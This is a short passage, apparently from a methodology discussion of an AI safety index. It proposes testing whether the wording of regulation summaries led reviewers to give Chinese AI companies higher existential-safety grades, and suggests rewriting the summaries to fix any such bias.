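Another group of reviewers could receive summaries that state which risk each rule covers, with findings such as "present but about a different risk". If that group gave Chinese companies lower existential-safety grades than reviewers with the ordinary summaries did, the ordinary summaries probably led some reviewers to assume that regulation covered catastrophic risk. The institute could then fix this by rewriting the summaries, without changing its indicators or replacing its panel.
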